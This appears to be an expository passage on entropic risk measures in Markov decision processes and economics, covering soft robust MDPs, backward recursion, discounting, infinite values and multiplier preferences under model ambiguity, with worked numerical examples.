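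Zhang, Hu and Li (2023), in *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs*, extend the equivalence to discounted tasks that go on forever. In a "soft robust" MDP, the opponent may choose any transition probabilities but pays a penalty for departing from the stated ones. A hard limit is a special case, with a penalty of zero inside the limit and infinity outside. When the penalty is relative entropy, the optimal value V of a state s satisfies

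V(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ C_β(V(s′)) },

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor and s′ the random next state. Zhang and colleagues prove that the robust and risk-sensitive problems then have the same values for every state and every fixed policy, along with the same optimal policy. Neither side gains from choosing at random or from changing its rule over time.

The theorem requires finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below one. It also requires the planner to apply the risk measure afresh at each step, which with discounting generally differs from applying C_β once to the whole return. The risk measure covers only the transitions, so if the policy picks actions at random, the planner takes a plain average over them. Under these conditions, the penalty doesn't depend on the policy. Earlier results for a closely related objective needed an opponent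 whose options changed with the planner's policy, which robust MDPs don't usually allow.

These results help with computation. Osogami notes that robust planning with uncertain transition probabilities is often intractable or too conservative, whereas a planner can solve the risk-sensitive version by working backwards with little more computation than usual. Penalizing the opponent at each step also requires no memory, since past penalties don't affect what it can do next. A limit on the whole run can require memory. For example, Grand-Clément describes an opponent that may change the probabilities at most k times, so the planner must count the changes so far. Separate limits at each step avoid this counting, but require a different β for each state and action. Kim and Sreenath, who train policies for simulated robots, found it too slow to solve for β at every step and trained a neural network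 to predict it.

### What the opponent cannot do

The opponent can only reweight outcomes that are possible under P. If an event has probability zero under P, any Q that gives it positive probability has infinite relative entropy, and the resulting penalty outweighs anything the opponent could gain. The planner therefore never guards against the event, however negative β is.

A very cautious planner is extremely sensitive to rare disasters in its model but ignores any disaster to which the model assigns zero probability. Suppose the coin flip also carries a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000. This lowers the average payoff by only a fifth of a cent. At β = −0.01, however, the opponent raises the chance of the loss to 99.9%, and the certainty equivalent falls from $37.99 to about −$619. If whoever specified P had rounded one in a million to zero, the certainty equivalent would have stayed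 at $37.99.

The same happens when a planner estimates C_β from simulated runs. A thousand simulated flips would almost certainly not include the $2,000 loss, and the opponent can only reweight the runs it has. Kim and Sreenath show that such estimates are too high on average for a risk-averse planner. Their method also trains the policy on several simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to those in which it does badly. This widens the range of possible outcomes, but a failure that none of the simulators can produce still has probability zero. To account for such failures, the planner has to change P itself, for example by giving some probability to outcomes that the original model left out.

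### The same choices from different motives

The tilted odds depend on the bet, so they are not a belief in the ordinary sense. A planner who believed that heads had a 27% chance would value a $100 ticket on heads at $27 and one on tails at $73. The planner with β = −0.01 values each at $37.99, because the opponent tilts the coin against whichever ticket the planner holds.

The planner's valuations also do not show why it is cautious. One person may be certain that the coin is fair but dislike the spread of payoffs, while another may care only about averages but doubt that the coin is fair. If β and θ match, both will pay up to $37.99 for the ticket, and they will agree about every other gamble with the same stated odds. QuantEcon distinguishes risk-sensitive preferences, which "apparently express no model distrust", from multiplier preferences, which express it through the penalty θ, even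 though both lead to the same formula. To tell the two people apart, an observer would need to see how they choose when they have good evidence for some odds and little for others.

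## How does the objective work when decisions follow one another?

In a task with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, a planner can maximise C_β of the whole return by working backwards from the last step. Suppose it is in state s and takes action a, which brings a known reward r(s, a) and a random next state s′. Write G for the sum of all later rewards. Then

E[exp(β(r + G))] = exp(βr) × E[ E[exp(βG) | s′] ].

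The reward r is not random, so it comes out of the average as a factor. The rest is an average in two stages, first over everything that can happen after s′ and then over s′ itself. The inner average equals exp(βc), where c is the certainty equivalent of G from s′. Taking logarithms and dividing by β therefore gives r + C_β(c). Since C_β never falls when a next state becomes more valuable, the best plan continues optimally from every next state. If V_t(s) is the highest certainty equivalent that the planner can reach from state s at step t, then

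V_t(s) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + C_β(V_{t+1}(s′)) },

with a value of zero after the last step. This is the ordinary Bellman recursion with C_β in place of the mean. Substituting W = exp(βV) turns the sum into a product. For negative β,

W_t(s) = min over actions a of { exp(βr(s, a)) × E[W_{t+1}(s′)] },

starting from W = 1 after the last step. For positive β, the minimum becomes a maximum.

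Suppose a machine earns $30 a day if its owner runs it gently and $50 if the owner runs it hard. If run hard, it has a 35% chance of breaking at the end of the day, and a broken machine earns nothing. The owner has three days. The table gives the value of each choice while the machine still works.

| Day | Hard, β = −0.01 | Gently, β = −0.01 | Hard, β = 0 | Gently, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $50.0 | $30.0 | $50.0 | $30.0 |
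| 2 | $79.5 | $80.0 | $82.5 | $80.0 |
| 1 | $94.3 | $110.0 | $103.6 | $112.5 |

The owner fills in the table from the top. On day 3 there are no later earnings to protect, so both planners run the machine hard. On day 2, a machine that survives is worth another $50. The risk-neutral planner values a 65% chance of this $50 at $32.5 and runs the machine hard, while the cautious planner, with β = −0.01, values it at $29.5 and runs the machine gently. In the multiplicative form, the cautious planner compares 0.451 for running it hard with 0.449 for running it gently, and chooses to run it gently because smaller values are better.

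The computation takes about as long as risk-neutral planning. For each step, state and action, the planner averages over the possible next states, so the work grows with the number of steps, the number of actions and the square of the number of states. The recursion could also use a different β at each branching point, as in the trees of Ortega and colleagues, but the result would no longer be C_β of the total.

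The delta property means that past rewards cannot change which option is best, so the planner doesn't need to keep track of them. A planner with logarithmic utility does, because its choice between a sure $40 and the coin flip depends on its wealth. If an earlier step can pay $50, the best choice now may depend on whether it did. Such a planner can add its running total to the state and work backwards as before, but this takes much more computation because the total is a continuous variable.

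### What else a planner can compute backwards

Two theorems show how unusual the exponential is in this respect. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, consider valuations of bounded payoffs that a planner can update at every date. Each valuation obeys the delta property, never falls when the payoff improves and gives zero to a payoff of zero. They add three requirements:

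- **Time consistency.** Valuing a payoff today gives the same answer as replacing it with its value at a later date and valuing that today.
- **Law invariance.** Today's value depends only on the probabilities of the final amounts.
- **Relevance.** Any possible loss, however unlikely, gives a payoff that is otherwise zero a negative value today.

If new, continuously distributed randomness arrives at every step, only the valuations C_β, which include the mean and the worst case, meet all these conditions. The best case fails the relevance condition because a loss that is possible but not certain leaves the best outcome unchanged.

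The delta property is essential here. Kupper and Schachermayer show in a companion theorem that if this property is dropped and some continuity conditions hold, the certainty equivalent of any continuous, strictly increasing utility function qualifies. The logarithmic planner can therefore be consistent over time, as long as it keeps track of its wealth.

Law invariance is also a stronger requirement than it looks, because the value cannot depend on when information arrives. If a coin toss decides a payment due tomorrow, the payment must have the same value today whether the coin lands today or tomorrow. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026), in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures*, prove that the uniqueness result already holds with two periods. They also show that if the value may depend on when information arrives, a planner can build a time-consistent valuation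 from almost any one-step risk measure by applying it backwards, one step at a time.

The other theorem, from *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023), concerns which functions of the return a planner can maximise exactly by backward recursion in every finite-horizon MDP without discounting. The planner keeps the probability distribution of future returns for each state, rather than a single number. At each state, it picks the action whose distribution scores best.

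For this to work, the score must have two properties. Improving one branch of a gamble must never make the whole gamble worse, and adding the same amount to two returns must never reverse their ranking. Together with continuity, the first property restricts the score to expected utility, and the second restricts the utility to be linear or exponential. The theorem therefore allows only C_β and scores that rank returns the same way, so keeping the whole distribution does not let a planner optimise any more goals exactly.

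Continuity here means that moving a little probability a short distance changes the score only a little. The worst case is not continuous, because an outcome of tiny probability can determine it. The theorem therefore does not cover it, even though a planner can compute it by working backwards. The theorem also concerns choosing a policy, which is harder than evaluating a fixed one. A planner can work backwards to compute the variance of a fixed policy's return by tracking the mean and the second moment together, but it generally cannot find the policy with the best mix of mean and variance this way.

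### Caution that fades with discounting

Discounting changes the recursion. By the scaling rule, C_β(γX) = γ × C_{βγ}(X), so a planner that applies C_β once to the whole discounted return must use a smaller parameter at each later step. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control*, write the resulting equation with the parameter as a second argument of the value function. In the notation used here, it is

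V(s, β) = max over actions a of { r(s, a) + γ C_{βγ}(V(s′, βγ)) }.

At step t, counting from zero, the effective parameter is βγ^t. This is the static objective.

Suppose at every step a planner with β = −0.01 and γ = 0.9 can either take $40 or flip a fresh coin for $100 or nothing. The choices are independent.

| Step | Effective parameter | Value of the flip | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0100 | $38.0 | $40 |
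| 1 | −0.0090 | $39.1 | $40 |
| 2 | −0.0081 | $40.1 | flip |
| 3 | −0.0073 | $41.1 | flip |

The planner takes the $40 twice and flips the coin from then on. It switches because a $100 prize at step 2 is worth only $81 when discounted to step 0, and a planner with constant absolute risk aversion is less cautious about smaller stakes. C_β of the discounted return is $438 for this plan, compared with $436 for flipping every time and $400 for always taking the $40.

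The plan works only if the planner keeps track of the current step. If it starts again at step 2 with β = −0.01, it will take the $40, and if it restarts this way at every step, it will never flip the coin. *Dynamic risk measures* (2010) shows that entropic valuations are time-consistent when their parameter stays constant. Measured in step-0 money, the original planner's β is constant, but the restarting planner's β becomes more negative with each restart.

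The planner's policy can therefore change over time even if the task doesn't, but it eventually stops changing if the MDP has finitely many states and actions. Jaquette stated this result in 1976. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner found parts of the original proof hard to verify and supplied a new one. They show that, for any discount factor, one fixed policy is optimal for all negative β close enough to zero, and one for all positive β close enough to zero. Since βγ^t shrinks towards zero, it must eventually enter one of these ranges. The final policy maximises the expected return and, for a risk-averse planner, breaks ties in favour of lower variance. The change may come late; with γ = 0.99, the planner in the example takes the $40 for the first 20 steps. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz point out that the policy may never settle if there are infinitely many states.

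To compute the policy, a planner can cut the task off after n steps and work backwards with the changing parameter. Hau, Petrik and Ghavamzadeh (2023), in *Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs*, also base their method on time-dependent risk levels. The bounds in Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner's proof give the optimal value to within 2γ^n/(1 − γ) times the largest possible reward. For rewards of up to $100 and γ = 0.9, a hundred steps reduce this to about five cents.

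Whether fading caution is reasonable depends on why the planner discounts. If it discounts because money earns interest, $100 later is worth less than $100 now, so a later flip is a smaller bet. Liu and Koenig (2012), in *Existence and Finiteness Conditions for Risk-Sensitive Planning*, object that no such interest exists for human life. A planner that discounts only to keep its sums finite would take more risks with lives the later they are at stake, without a good reason.

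Another common reason for discounting is that the task might end. For a risk-neutral planner, γ = 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance of ending after each step. This equivalence fails for a risk-averse planner because the uncertain ending adds risk. At β = −0.01, taking $40 at every step is worth $400 with discounting. If the task instead has a 10% chance of ending after each payment, the same policy is worth only about $178. *Stationary Policies are Optimal in Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with EVaR* (2024) uses the undiscounted total instead. The risk parameter then stays at β at every step, and one fixed policy can be optimal throughout.

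### Applying the measure afresh at each step

The recursive objective keeps discounting but uses the same β at every step, so C_β(V(s′)) replaces C_{βγ}(V(s′, βγ)) in the static equation. The result is Zhang, Hu and Li's equation for soft robust MDPs. In the coin example the reward is random, so the planner applies C_β to it too. It values every flip at $38.0 and takes the $40 every time. The static and recursive objectives are the same without discounting, but with discounting the recursive planner no longer measures the risk of the total return. By that measure, its policy is worth $400, although a policy worth $438 was available.

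The recursive value also depends on when the planner learns the outcome. Suppose a coin flip decides whether the planner receives $100 or nothing at step 2, with γ = 0.9 and β = −0.01. The recursive value at step 0 is $31.68 if the planner learns the result at step 1, and $30.77 if it learns the result only at step 2. The static value is $32.51 in both cases, because the discounted return is $81 or nothing with equal probability. The recursive planner would therefore pay up to 91 cents to learn the result a step earlier, even if it could do nothing with the information. The recursive objective is still time-consistent, and Kupper and Schachermayer's theorem doesn't rule it out because it violates law invariance.

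The two objectives are easy to confuse. Thoppe, Prashanth and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, build learning algorithms on the recursive equation, which they trace to work by Porteus in 1975. One of their theorems equates the equation's solution with the expected exponential utility of the discounted return. The two generally differ if anything after the next step is random, because the average of exp(βγG) is then smaller than the γ-th power of the average of exp(βG). The algorithms still solve the recursive problem. In the paper's example, an action gives a reward of 1 but has a 1% chance of leading to a state where the reward is −10 forever. With γ = 0.9, a risk-neutral planner values the action at 0.92 and takes it. The recursive planner with β = −0.1 values it at −47.6 and chooses a safe action worth zero.

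The main argument for the recursive objective is that it always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) notes. The planner doesn't need to track the time step, and the policy remains optimal when it replans. Applying the equation repeatedly also converges to the solution, with the error shrinking by at least a factor of γ each time. *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) uses the same objective to learn from recorded data, although learning also requires enough samples.

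Singh, Chow and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, argue for evaluating risk step by step in automatic control. They warn that risk measures that are not time-consistent can lead a controller to seek losses deliberately, or to treat a state as dangerous when every possible outcome there is favourable. Their method uses coherent one-step measures. They accept that the entropic measure can be time-consistent, but object to its numerical problems and its extreme caution at high stakes.

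The static objective is easier to interpret because it is the certainty equivalent of a quantity someone might care about. In their later paper on entropic planning, Marthe and colleagues criticise recursive measures for optimising something other than the chosen risk measure, often a poor approximation to it. The better choice depends on the task. The static objective suits an investor who will spend the total at the end and so should care about its distribution. The recursive objective makes more sense for a controller that runs indefinitely, because it has no natural step 0 and it would be odd for its caution to depend on how long ago someone switched it on.

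### When the value is infinite

If rewards are bounded, either a fixed number of steps or discounting is enough to keep C_β finite. Without either, a task of random length can have a value of minus infinity even if it is certain to end and its average cost is small. Liu and Koenig describe an agent that reaches its goal with probability one half at each step. It can choose an action that costs 1 per step or one that costs 2, so the average total cost is 2 or 4. Their utility function corresponds to β = −ln 2, or about −0.69. With the lower-cost action, each extra step doubles the disutility and halves the probability, so every possible length adds the same amount to an infinite sum. The higher-cost action also has a value of minus infinity. The planner therefore has no basis for preferring the first action, although it costs half as much per step.

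If each step costs c and the task continues with probability q, the value is finite only if q × exp(|β|c) is below 1. Suppose a step costs $10 and has a 10% chance of finishing the task, so the average total cost is $100. The task is worth −$303 at β = −0.01 and −$546 at β = −0.0105, and its value is minus infinity when β is below about −0.01054. This threshold exists because the imagined opponent can keep the task going for certain by incurring a penalty of θ ln(1/0.9) per step. When θ is low enough that the penalty is less than the $10 the planner loses at each step, the opponent gains by never letting the task end.

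Liu and Koenig review conditions that keep values finite. If all rewards are zero or negative, a risk-averse planner needs at least one policy with a finite value from every state. If all rewards are zero or positive, values stay finite for a risk-averse planner but can be plus infinity for a risk-seeking one.

For tasks that never end, planners can instead maximise the certainty equivalent per step, which is the limit of C_β of the first n rewards divided by n as n grows. For a fixed policy under which every state can eventually reach every other, this equals (1/β) ln λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries p(s′|s) × exp(βr(s)). Averaging over time keeps the value finite, but the underlying difficulty remains. At β = −0.02, the $10-a-step task has a value of −$4.73 per step from its starting state, even though it is certain to finish and costs nothing afterwards.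 The value from the finished state is zero, and a risk-neutral planner would assign zero to both states.

Unbounded costs can make the value infinite after a single step. A standard problem in engineering is to keep a quantity x near zero by applying a correction u, while random noise w disturbs it:

x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + w_t.

Each step costs x² + u², where x is the state and u is the control, and the final state costs x². The noise is normal with mean zero and variance σ². Jacobson (1973) and Whittle (1981) studied such linear-quadratic problems with an exponential objective. They found a critical β beyond which no policy has a finite cost.

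Write b for |β|, and suppose the cost still to come from the next state y is Py², plus a constant. If y has mean m = x + u, its certainty-equivalent cost is

(1/b) ln E[exp(bPy²)] = Pm²/(1 − 2bσ²P) + a term that does not depend on m,

as long as 2bσ²P is below 1. Otherwise the average is infinite, because large values of y² add to the exponential faster than the normal distribution makes them rare.

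Now let σ² = 1 and write K for P/(1 − 2bP). The controller minimises u² + K(x + u)², which gives u = −Kx/(1 + K). One step earlier, P becomes 1 + K/(1 + K). Starting from P = 1 at the end and working backwards over many steps, P settles at

P = ½ × (1 + √(1 + 4/(1 − 2b))), if b is below 0.25.

A risk-neutral controller has P = 1.618 and corrects about 62% of the deviation at each step. A risk-averse controller corrects 76% at b = 0.125 and almost all of it as b approaches 0.25. Beyond 0.25, the cost is infinite for any task that is long enough. At b = 0.3, for example, the cost is finite for a task with one correction but infinite for a task with two. For other noise levels, the critical value of b is 1/(4σ²), so noisier systems allow less risk aversion.

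When the opponent shifts the mean of the noise by d, it incurs a penalty of θd²/(2σ²) and, for large d, adds about Pd² to the later cost. Both terms grow with the square of d, so once P exceeds θ/(2σ²), the opponent always gains more from a larger shift. The controller cannot cancel the shift because it must choose its correction before the noise arrives.

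## How can the parameter express trust in a model?

Economists distinguish risk, which is chance within a known model, from ambiguity, which is doubt about which model is right. A planner faces risk when it knows a coin is fair but not how the coin will land, and ambiguity when it doubts that the coin is fair. A planner can apply the exponential formula to either, but β measures trust in a model only when it applies the formula to ambiguity.

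Suppose an urn holds 100 balls. Either 90 of them win or 10 do, and the planner thinks the two cases equally likely. A bet pays $100 if a randomly drawn ball wins. The overall chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as for the coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The table shows what the two bets are worth at β = −0.01, depending on where the planner applies β.

| β applied to | Coin | Urn |
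|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | $38.0 | $38.0 |
| Only the belief about the urn | $50.0 | $42.2 |
| Only the chance in each draw | $38.0 | $45.3 |

In the first row, the planner merges both kinds of uncertainty into a single 50% chance, so the bets look identical. In the second, it takes a plain average within each model, which makes the ticket worth $90 or $10, and applies C_β to those two values:

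−100 × ln(0.5 × exp(−0.9) + 0.5 × exp(−0.1)) = $42.2.

The coin has only one model, so it keeps its average value of $50. The planner's imagined opponent can now change the belief about which urn it is, but not the odds of the draw from each urn. It raises the probability of the bad urn from 50% to 69%, which lowers the average payoff to $34.8, and the penalty for changing the belief adds back $7.4.

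The planner in the third row is averse to chance but not to doubt, and it prefers the urn to the coin. The draw from either possible urn is fairly predictable, so the planner's risk premium is $5.9 for the good urn and $3.5 for the bad one, compared with $12.0 for the coin.

A planner can also use two parameters, one for the draw and one for the belief. With −0.01 for the draw and −0.02 for the belief, the coin is worth $38.0 and the urn $31.6. If both parameters are −0.01, the urn is also worth $38.0. The planner therefore prefers the coin only if it is more averse to doubt about its belief than to chance in the draw.

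Many people do prefer the coin. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on in either urn, but they would rather bet on the urn with known contents. A single probability for red cannot explain this. People who are indifferent between the colours in the unknown urn must give each a probability of 50%, and an expected-utility planner with those probabilities values the two urns equally, however risk-averse it is. This is Ellsberg's paradox, and the second row of the table shows the same pattern.

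Doubt about a model also doesn't average out over repeated bets. If a planner applies β = −0.01 only to its belief about the model, it values ten coin flips at $500. Ten tickets on the same urn, with the ball replaced after each draw, also pay $500 on average, but the planner values them at only $169 because they pay an average of $900 if the urn is good and $100 if it is bad.

### Planning with a biased belief

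Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016), in *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, build this kind of distrust into a planner for many steps. For each state s and action a, the planner has a belief μ over possible models m, each with its own transition probabilities. The value of an action is

F(s, a) = (1/β) ln Σ_m μ(m|s, a) exp(β E_m[r + γF(s′)]).

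Within each model m, the planner takes the plain average E_m of the reward r plus the discounted value of the next state, γF(s′). It applies β only across models. The biased belief is the tilted distribution for this problem, proportional to μ(m|s, a) exp(β E_m[r + γF(s′)]).

The planner's own choices have a separate parameter, α, and a default policy ρ:

F(s) = (1/α) ln Σ_a ρ(a|s) exp(αF(s, a)).

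The planner then picks each action with a probability proportional to ρ(a|s) exp(αF(s, a)). When α is zero, it follows the default policy, and as α grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best action. To find the values, it starts from any guess for F and applies the two equations repeatedly. This converges, as it does for the recursive objective.

Several familiar planners are special cases. When α is very large and β approaches zero, the planner trusts its belief completely and maximises the average over models. As β goes to minus infinity, it plans for the worst model it considers possible, and as β goes to plus infinity, it plans for the best one. If the belief puts all its probability on one model, β has no effect.

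The recursion treats the model as if a new one were drawn from the belief at every step, so it understates the danger of one error that persists. Without discounting or learning, for example, it would value the ten urn tickets at 10 × $42.2 = $422, not $169.

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested the planner in a grid world, where an agent moves from a start tile to a goal. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, -1 for falling into a hole, and -0.01 for an ordinary step. Some tiles, called chance tiles, push the agent to a neighbouring tile with probabilities the agent does not know. In the first experiment, the agent started with a uniform belief about these tiles and did not learn. The table shows the routes it preferred.

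| | Pessimistic, β = −400 | Optimistic, β = +400 |
|---|---|---|
| α = 3 | Broad upper corridor | Broad lower corridor, counting on favourable chance tiles |
| α = 11 | Narrow upper corridor, without chance tiles | Narrow lower corridor, through two chance tiles |

β decided whether the agent risked the unknown tiles. α decided how narrow a corridor it could use, because an agent with a low α often moves at random and might stumble into a hole. The values of β were close to the limiting cases. At |β| = 400, a unit of relative entropy costs 0.0025, a quarter of the cost of one step, so the experiment says little about moderate distrust.

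In the second experiment, which ran for 300 steps, the agent updated its belief and replanned each time it entered a chance tile. A lower α made it explore more but could reduce its long-run reward, because it kept acting partly at random. A high positive β also encouraged exploration, without a lasting loss of reward, but it could make the agent persist with a bad plan. The agent with the lowest β did better at the very beginning.

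Grau-Moya and colleagues conclude that β stops affecting performance once enough data have removed the uncertainty about the model. But the three values they tested in this experiment were all positive, and a pessimistic agent may never collect enough data. Suppose that each day a planner can take $45 or draw from the urn, and it considers only that day's payoff. At β = −0.01, it values the urn at $42.2, so it takes the $45 every time and never learns which urn it has. A planner that trusts its belief would try the urn at least once.

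### Multiplier preferences and smooth ambiguity

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced a similar idea in 2001 under the name multiplier preferences. The planner has a best guess q about the probabilities but does not fully trust it, so it ranks options by

min over p of { E_p[u(X)] + θ KL(p‖q) }.

This is the variational formula with utility in place of money. *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences* (Strzalecki, 2011) describes θ as a measure of trust in q, where an infinite θ means full trust.

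Relative entropy is only one of many possible penalties. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini studied the general case in 2006, with any suitable convex penalty c(p) in place of θ KL(p‖q). They showed that a planner has preferences of this form if its choices satisfy six axioms. Four are standard requirements, for example that the planner can rank all options consistently. The other two are more specific:

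- **Weak certainty independence.** If the planner mixes two options with the same known lottery in fixed proportions, its ranking of the mixtures doesn't depend on which known lottery it uses.
- **Uncertainty aversion.** If two options are equally good, a known lottery between them is at least as good as either.

Ellsberg's unknown urn illustrates the second axiom. Bets on red and on black are equally good, but tossing a fair coin to choose the colour removes the doubt and leaves only the risk, because the chance of winning is then 50% whatever the urn contains.

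Strzalecki proved that one more requirement, Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, rules out every penalty except relative entropy and so leaves only multiplier preferences, given a technical continuity condition and at least three separate events that matter to the planner. Under this principle, if two options have the same result whenever some event doesn't happen, the planner's ranking of them doesn't depend on what that result is. This implies that the planner averages some function φ of utility over the possible states. Weak certainty independence then implies that adding the same amount of utility to both options in every state never changes their ranking. φ must therefore be linear or exponential, for the same reason that only linear and exponential utility functions have the delta property for money.

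The sure-thing principle rules out some common preferences. In another of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets differs from the first only in that a yellow ball also wins, so the two preferences together violate the principle. A planner can make both choices if it applies θ to the contents of the urn, but not if it applies θ directly to the colour of the ball.

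Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth ambiguity model, from 2005, takes this second approach. The planner computes the expected utility under each model, transforms it with a function φ, and averages the results over its belief about the models:

E_μ[ φ( E_m[u(X)] ) ].

If φ is concave, the planner dislikes uncertainty about the model. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, point out that an exponential φ gives the same ranking as a relative-entropy penalty on changes to the belief. The urn's $42.2 value is an example with linear utility. Strzalecki's version applies the penalty to the draw itself whenever the odds are unstated. With the same parameter, it would value a bet on the unknown urn at $38.0, or at $50 if the odds were known.

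Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about how much weight each model deserves from misspecification, which means that a model's own probabilities may be wrong in unknown ways. They give each problem its own penalty. The $31.6 value of the urn corresponds to penalties of $50 per unit for changing the belief and $100 per unit for changing the draw. Equal penalties amount to a single penalty on the whole joint distribution, which Hansen and Sargent find too restrictive for many problems.

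### Which choices reveal distrust

Distrust and risk aversion can lead to the same choices, so an observer has to compare a bet with known odds and a bet without them to tell the two apart. In Strzalecki's procedure, the observer first asks what sure amount a person would accept in place of a bet with known odds, which gives the curvature of utility. The observer then asks about the same bet on the unknown urn, which gives θ. Someone who values the first bet at $50 and the second at $38 is risk-neutral and has θ = $100. Someone who values both at $38 is risk-averse but shows no extra distrust of the unknown urn.

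The coin toss in the uncertainty-aversion axiom is another test. A planner that applies β = −0.01 only to its belief about the 90-or-10 urn would pay up to $7.8 to choose its winning colour by a fair toss, provided it judges the toss and the draw as one bet. A planner that applies β to every outcome would pay nothing for the toss, since its overall chance of winning is 50% with or without it.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring ambiguity attitude*, avoid measuring utility altogether. They ask what known chance of winning a prize is as good as a bet on one colour from an unknown urn. For a prize z, and with β as the sign convention, this matching probability is

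r = ln(0.5 × exp(βz) + 0.5) / (βz).

It is below 50% for people who distrust the unknown urn and above 50% for people who welcome the uncertainty. The original multiplier preferences allow only distrust, so Baillon and colleagues extended the axioms to cover both signs of the parameter.

They applied the method to existing surveys of about 1,800 Dutch and 3,200 American adults, with a prize of 15 euros or dollars. The median matching probability was 40.6% in the Netherlands and 47.0% in the United States, corresponding to β of about −0.05 and −0.02. Nearly 23% of the Dutch and 36% of the American respondents had a positive β. In both countries, people with more education or higher incomes had a β slightly closer to zero.

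Baillon and colleagues caution that one parameter cannot separate a person's dislike of ambiguity from how much ambiguity they perceive. The estimates also shouldn't be applied to larger prizes. If utility is roughly linear up to $100, β = −0.05 implies a matching probability of only 14% for a $100 prize. Exponential utility for money exaggerates caution at high stakes in the same way.

### Setting the price by how detectable an error is

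Someone who builds a planner can rarely set θ by asking it about urns. Economists often use detection-error probabilities instead, which measure how hard it is to use data to distinguish the worst-case model implied by a given θ from the planner's best guess. An observer sees T observations and picks the model under which they are more likely. The detection-error probability p is the average of the observer's error rates when each model is true. It is 50% if the models are the same and falls towards zero as they become easier to tell apart.

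For the $100 coin flip at β = −0.01, the worst-case model gives a 73% chance of winning nothing. An observer would confuse this coin with a fair one about 22% of the time after ten flips, and less than 5% of the time after 50. It is therefore easier to justify worrying about such a bias after ten flips than after 50.

If observations are normal with standard deviation 1 and the worst-case model shifts their mean by w, the error probability has a simple formula, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution:

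p = Φ(−|w|√T / 2).

QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?*, an online lecture, applies it to US consumption growth over 235 quarters. Setting p = 0.10 gives |w| = 2 × 1.28 / √235, or about 0.167 standard deviations per quarter. In the lecture's model, consumption follows a random walk, utility is logarithmic, the standard deviation of quarterly growth is 0.005 and the discount factor is 0.995. Then

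θ = 0.005 / ((1 − 0.995) × 0.167) ≈ 5.98.

To explain why stocks earn so much more than safe bonds, earlier models needed a coefficient of relative risk aversion (aversion to proportional changes in consumption) of about 50 or more. The economist Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such values in people's insurance or investment choices. *Doubts or Variability?* (Barillas, Hansen and Sargent, 2009), the article the lecture explains, interprets the coefficient as doubt about the model of consumption growth. With p = 0.10, moderate doubt has the same effect on choices as a coefficient of about 34.

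The two readings fit the same choices but lead to different conclusions about policy. By QuantEcon's figures, the consumer would give up over 30 times as much to remove doubt about the model as to remove the fluctuations. High returns on stocks would then be weak evidence about the benefit of smoothing out recessions.

An error probability is also easier to carry over from one model to another than θ. A p of 0.10 corresponds to a coefficient of about 34 if consumption follows a random walk, but about 168 if consumption tends to return to a trend. Someone still has to decide which p is reasonable, but an error probability is easier to judge than a penalty per unit of relative entropy.

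### Does distrust fade with evidence?

A planner should arguably trust its model more as evidence accumulates. With a fixed β, whether it does depends on where it applies β. Suppose the planner draws from the 90-or-10 urn, replaces the ball each time, and keeps winning. The table compares the average value of the next ticket with its value when β = −0.01 applies only to the belief.

| Winning draws so far | Average value | Value at β = −0.01 | Difference |
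|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50.00 | $42.20 | $7.80 |
| 1 | $82.00 | $78.44 | $3.56 |
| 2 | $89.02 | $88.52 | $0.51 |
| 3 | $89.89 | $89.83 | $0.06 |

Here the distrust fades without any change to β. If the planner applies β to the draw instead, it values the ticket at $84.1 rather than the full $90, even when it is certain that the urn is good. This makes sense if the planner dislikes risk. But if the $5.9 premium is meant to express doubt about the 90% figure, it should shrink after thousands of draws confirm the figure.

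One reply is to reset θ as the data grow. If θ stays at 5.98 in the consumption example and the sample becomes four times as long, the detection-error probability drops from 10% to about 0.5%. The planner would then guard against a model that the data could almost certainly rule out. To keep that probability at 10%, θ must double, because the required θ grows with the square root of the sample size.

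Another reply is that learning can only compare the possibilities a planner considers. Hansen and Sargent stress that learning from data usually means estimating the parameters of a given family of models, and the whole family may be wrong. Suppose the urn has 60 winning balls, but the planner still considers only 90 or 10. After 60 wins in 100 draws, the odds in favour of 90 are 9²⁰ to 1, or about 10¹⁹ to 1. A planner that applies β only to its belief now has no distrust left and values the ticket at $90, although the ticket is worth $60 on average.

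A second penalty, on the draw itself, keeps some protection. With β = −0.01 for this penalty, the planner values the ticket at $84.1, which is still too high, but the guarantee from the variational formula now covers the real urn. The relative entropy between a 60% and a 90% chance is 0.311. Dividing it by |β| gives $31.1, so the average payoff is at least $84.1 − $31.1 = $53.0.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues gave an axiomatic basis for such preferences in 2025. As Hansen and Sargent describe the theory, the planner has a set of structured models and allows for each to be misspecified. It first compares options model by model, which leaves some pairs unranked, then uses its aversion to ambiguity across the models to complete the ranking. Evidence can narrow down the structured models without removing the allowance for error in those that remain.

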